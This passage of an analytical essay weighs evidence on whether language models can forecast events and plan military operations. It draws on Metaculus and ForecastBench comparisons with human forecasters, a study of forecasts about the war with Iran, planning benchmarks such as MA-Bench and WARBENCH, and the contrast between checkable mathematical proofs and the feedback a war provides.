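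Brenner's argument about reactions is harder to answer. Governments adjust to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Handel's paradox, which Brenner cites, is an extreme case: the riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. The chance of an attack then depends partly on the defender's forecast.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) is written for commanders who are considering AI tools that help with decisions. It warns that models can fail when the context changes. In its civilian example, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. This is brittleness in a forecaster rather than a detector. The paper also warns that some uncertainty remains however much data a model has. Enough tosses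 will show that a coin is fair but won't help anyone predict the next toss, and an enemy's next move can be similarly unpredictable.

Better training might reduce the first of these two problems. The second affects human forecasters as well as machines, so it is a reason to prefer a human only if the human does better under the same uncertainty.

### Which premises survive language models

In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that nobody can rely on machine predictions when there are no data on the situation in question. This is almost true by definition for a narrow model, which learns from labelled cases. A language model learns from general text, including histories, memoirs and doctrine, and can be given the day's news. Its training text may not cover a landing on a particular island, but it does cover Gallipoli and Inchon, tides, and how much a landing ship carries. People can now test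 whether such training produces good predictions about a new situation.

The premise about judgment holds when judgment means deciding how much an outcome matters. A language model can propose a value for L, the harm done by hitting a bus, but nothing in its training gives it the authority to set one. People also use "judgment" for making sense of an unclear situation, such as working out which reports matter and what the enemy wants. This is much closer to prediction, and models may learn to do it. If they do, the comparison with bread and butter weakens, since cheap bread does not raise the price of butter when a cheap substitute for butter arrives at the same time.

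The opponent who changes the problem is still there, whichever kind of model an army uses.

### Forecasts of events after the training cutoff

A fair test of forecasting has to use events that happened after the model's training ended. Researchers have sometimes asked models about older events and told them to ignore what they know, but the title of *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) suggests that this does not reproduce real ignorance.

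The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared people and machines on future events since 2024. Developers enter bots, programs that typically search the news and use language models to estimate probabilities. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and sets them against the combined forecasts of ten professionals, who answer the same questions without the bots seeing their answers. On a yes-or-no question the score is

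100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Below zero, the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the results so far.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
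| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave the right answer a 50% probability when the professionals gave it 61%. The summer 2026 gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could still be somewhat worse than the professionals or already somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so an army that bought an average system should not expect the results of the best ten.

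ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, gives similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the humans and the AI systems answered different questions and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports complaints that many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data helps more than judgment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that its human baseline is ageing, a problem the Metaculus comparison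 avoids.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a different weakness. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the market price. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were shown, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Superforecasters had not beaten it either, so the weakness is not specific to machines. But a general trying to predict a secret attack has no well-informed market price to start from.

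The results still count against the view that models need labelled cases of each kind of event. Nobody trained these bots on a thousand examples of a company filing to go public. But typical Metaculus questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. These were familiar kinds of event with unknown outcomes, so success on them is stronger evidence that models can handle new cases of such events than that they can handle new kinds of war.

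Metaculus also runs its own bots and instructs them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible for forecasting car deliveries, but CIA analysts reasoned in roughly the same way about Cuba.

That habit barely worsens a forecaster's average score. Suppose that one in ten crises of some kind ends in a surprise attack. One forecaster always says 10%, while another trusts the status quo and always says 2%. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability, y is 1 if the attack comes and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The first forecaster averages 0.0900 and the second 0.0964. It would take about 225 independent crises for the gap to reach twice its standard error. A defender might put troops on alert at 10% and leave them in barracks at 2%, but there will not be 225 comparable crises to show which forecaster to trust.

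### Five models and the war with Iran

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the war with Iran, which began after their training had ended. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026. At each one they gave the models only the news published up to then and asked for probabilities, on 42 questions in all. The score was 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

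The average score was 0.72, but answering 100% to every question might have done about as well. That strategy would score the share of events that came true, which is 0.71 if 30 of the 42 events happened. Yes was the likely answer to several questions, such as whether attacks on tankers could make oil prices volatile. The study also has no human forecasters for comparison.

The differences between topics are more informative. The models averaged 0.79 on economic effects, such as those of Qatar stopping gas production, but 0.67 on escalation to other countries and on political signals. They did worst, at 0.55, on questions about how the war would spread once nine countries were involved. A gas shortage follows a pattern that has appeared many times, whereas a government's decision to join a war depends on a few people and what they expect others to do. The questions may also have differed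 in difficulty for other reasons, and only nine were on economics.

The models' explanations offer a small test of Brenner's worry about precedents. Iran had responded weakly to American strikes in June 2025, and a system that only extended the past would have predicted another weak response. After the first strikes of 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash both wrote that the earlier episode was a poor guide, because Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and had less reason for caution. Discounting a precedent in this way is the opposite of the Cuban mistake. But the models were given hundreds of news articles, some of which may already have made this point. Before the strikes, all five models had predicted that the crisis would end fairly quickly, and their forecasts of how it would end became more pessimistic as the fighting spread.

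### Military planning on unfamiliar cases

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which planners establish what their orders require before anyone proposes a course of action. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 items for grading the models' briefs. None of this text had been on the web, so the models could not have memorised it.

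The best model got 62% of the items right. Across 16 of the models, briefs met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer something that no document stated. Most failures were omissions. In a crisis set in Cuba, for example, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and called for releasing evidence of its killings, but did not explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

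These scores are hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not commission any briefs from human planning teams, which need a week or more to write one. The models also lost some points because of a 3,000-word limit. The benchmark can't measure how much unfamiliarity lowers scores, because all ten crises are equally new. The fall from 58% to 33% reflects how much inference an item needs, and scores might fall just as much on a famous historical crisis.

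Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, come closer to varying how familiar the scenarios are to the models. They replaced the names in its 136 historical scenarios with labels such as "Nation A" and discarded scenarios that the models seemed to remember. The tactical decisions of nine models became much worse in complex terrain, when one side was far stronger than the other, and when the researchers removed information from the scenarios.

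Lopsided wars may be harder to plan for, which could explain this result without brittleness. They are not rare or obscure, since one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one in 52% of the scenarios, and many books cover insurgency. The more sensitive check for memorised scenarios worked only on open models, so some of the closed models' higher scores could come from recall.

Nobody appears to have published a planning test that changes only how unfamiliar the scenario is. Such a test would not be difficult to design. Experts could write several versions of one tactical problem, keeping the terrain and forces the same but including a historical weapon in one version and an invented weapon of equal power in another. Human planners would need to attempt the same versions, since unfamiliarity may lower their scores too.

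Written scenarios also leave out the opponent's reaction. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game where each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The table shows why the game is difficult, with an example of 100 troops and five battlefields.

| Plan | Troops on each battlefield | Beats |
|---|---|---|
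| A | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | D, by 3 to 2 |
| B | 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 | A, by 4 to 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 33, 33, 34 | B, by 3 to 2 |
| D | 10, 10, 35, 35, 10 | C, by 4 to 1 |

In Colonel Blotto, every plan loses to some other plan, so a good choice depends on what the other players are likely to do. Human players beat the language models, which bunched their allocations around conspicuous numbers and adapted too little to their opponents. The result depends on the models and prompts tested, and stronger models may do better. But the game is old and its rules are simple, so a lack of precedents probably doesn't explain the models' losses.

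### Why a proof is easier to learn from than a war

Models can produce results that were not in their training data, though critics sometimes say they can only repeat it. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because no proof existed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, adds that the proof extends to the generalised version of the hypothesis, and that a separate proof of that version by people alone appeared on the same day.

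That was joint work, so it doesn't show what a model can do alone. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested this with ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not made public. Each AI system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the answers, and First Proof reports that the best system solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and a system built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none.

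This counts heavily against the AI Now Institute's view that generative models are unlikely to solve tasks outside their training data. Earlier AI solutions to open mathematical problems had already helped to change the mind of a sceptical forecaster by August 2026. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. (De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.)

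Success in mathematics is weaker evidence than it looks, though, that a model can plan for war. A new theorem obeys the same rules of logic as the old ones, so practice on many proofs teaches a model the right skill. But in a new war, the methods that worked in the last one may fail.

Mathematicians can also check a proof. If they write it in a formal language, a computer can do so almost at once, and developers can use such checks to train a model on a huge number of problems. Checking helps again when the model is in use. Suppose that one attempt in 20 succeeds. With a reliable check, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts is right, and that the user can identify it, is

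1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A military staff can easily ask a model for 60 plans. But if 5% of the plans are good and the staff cannot tell which, its chance of choosing a good one is 5%, however many it requests.

Expert review is a poor substitute for such a check. When four trained planners graded the same 190 items for MA-Bench, they split two against two on 26 of them, even though they only had to decide whether a brief met a written requirement. Agreeing on whether a plan would defeat the enemy is much harder.

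The outcome of a war eventually shows whether a plan was good, but slowly and ambiguously. A bad plan can succeed by luck, and nobody can rerun the campaign to see whether another plan would have done better. The enemy also learns from a plan that works, so using the plan changes how likely it is to succeed again. This is a form of distribution shift that theorem proving does not have, since a theorem stays true however often it is proved.

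Armies could simulate the feedback with a computer wargame, which can play out thousands of battles in an afternoon for a planner to learn from. But the wargame would then take the place of the proof checker, and would itself need checking. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from those based on physics, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated. A planner trained on a faulty wargame would learn to beat the wargame, much as the roadside detector learned the texture that a game engine had drawn.

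Software can reliably check some parts of a plan, such as whether the fuel will last, a bridge will carry a tank or a missile can reach its target. A foundation model's skill in mathematics should transfer best to these parts, which resemble the logistics work where Goldfarb and Lindsay already expected machines to do well.

Forecasting provides more feedback than war but less than mathematics. Each Metaculus tournament settles a hundred or more questions within months, and the bots closed most of their gap with the professionals in about a year. An army could create similar feedback by having its models forecast small events during exercises and operations, such as whether an enemy brigade will move by Friday, and scoring every answer. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* already recommends that units document the flaws of AI systems and the mistakes of their users, as they do with accidents.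 Within a year, such records could show whether a model's short-range forecasts can be trusted in a particular theatre. They would be much less useful for judging its warnings of a surprise attack, because there would be few attacks to score.
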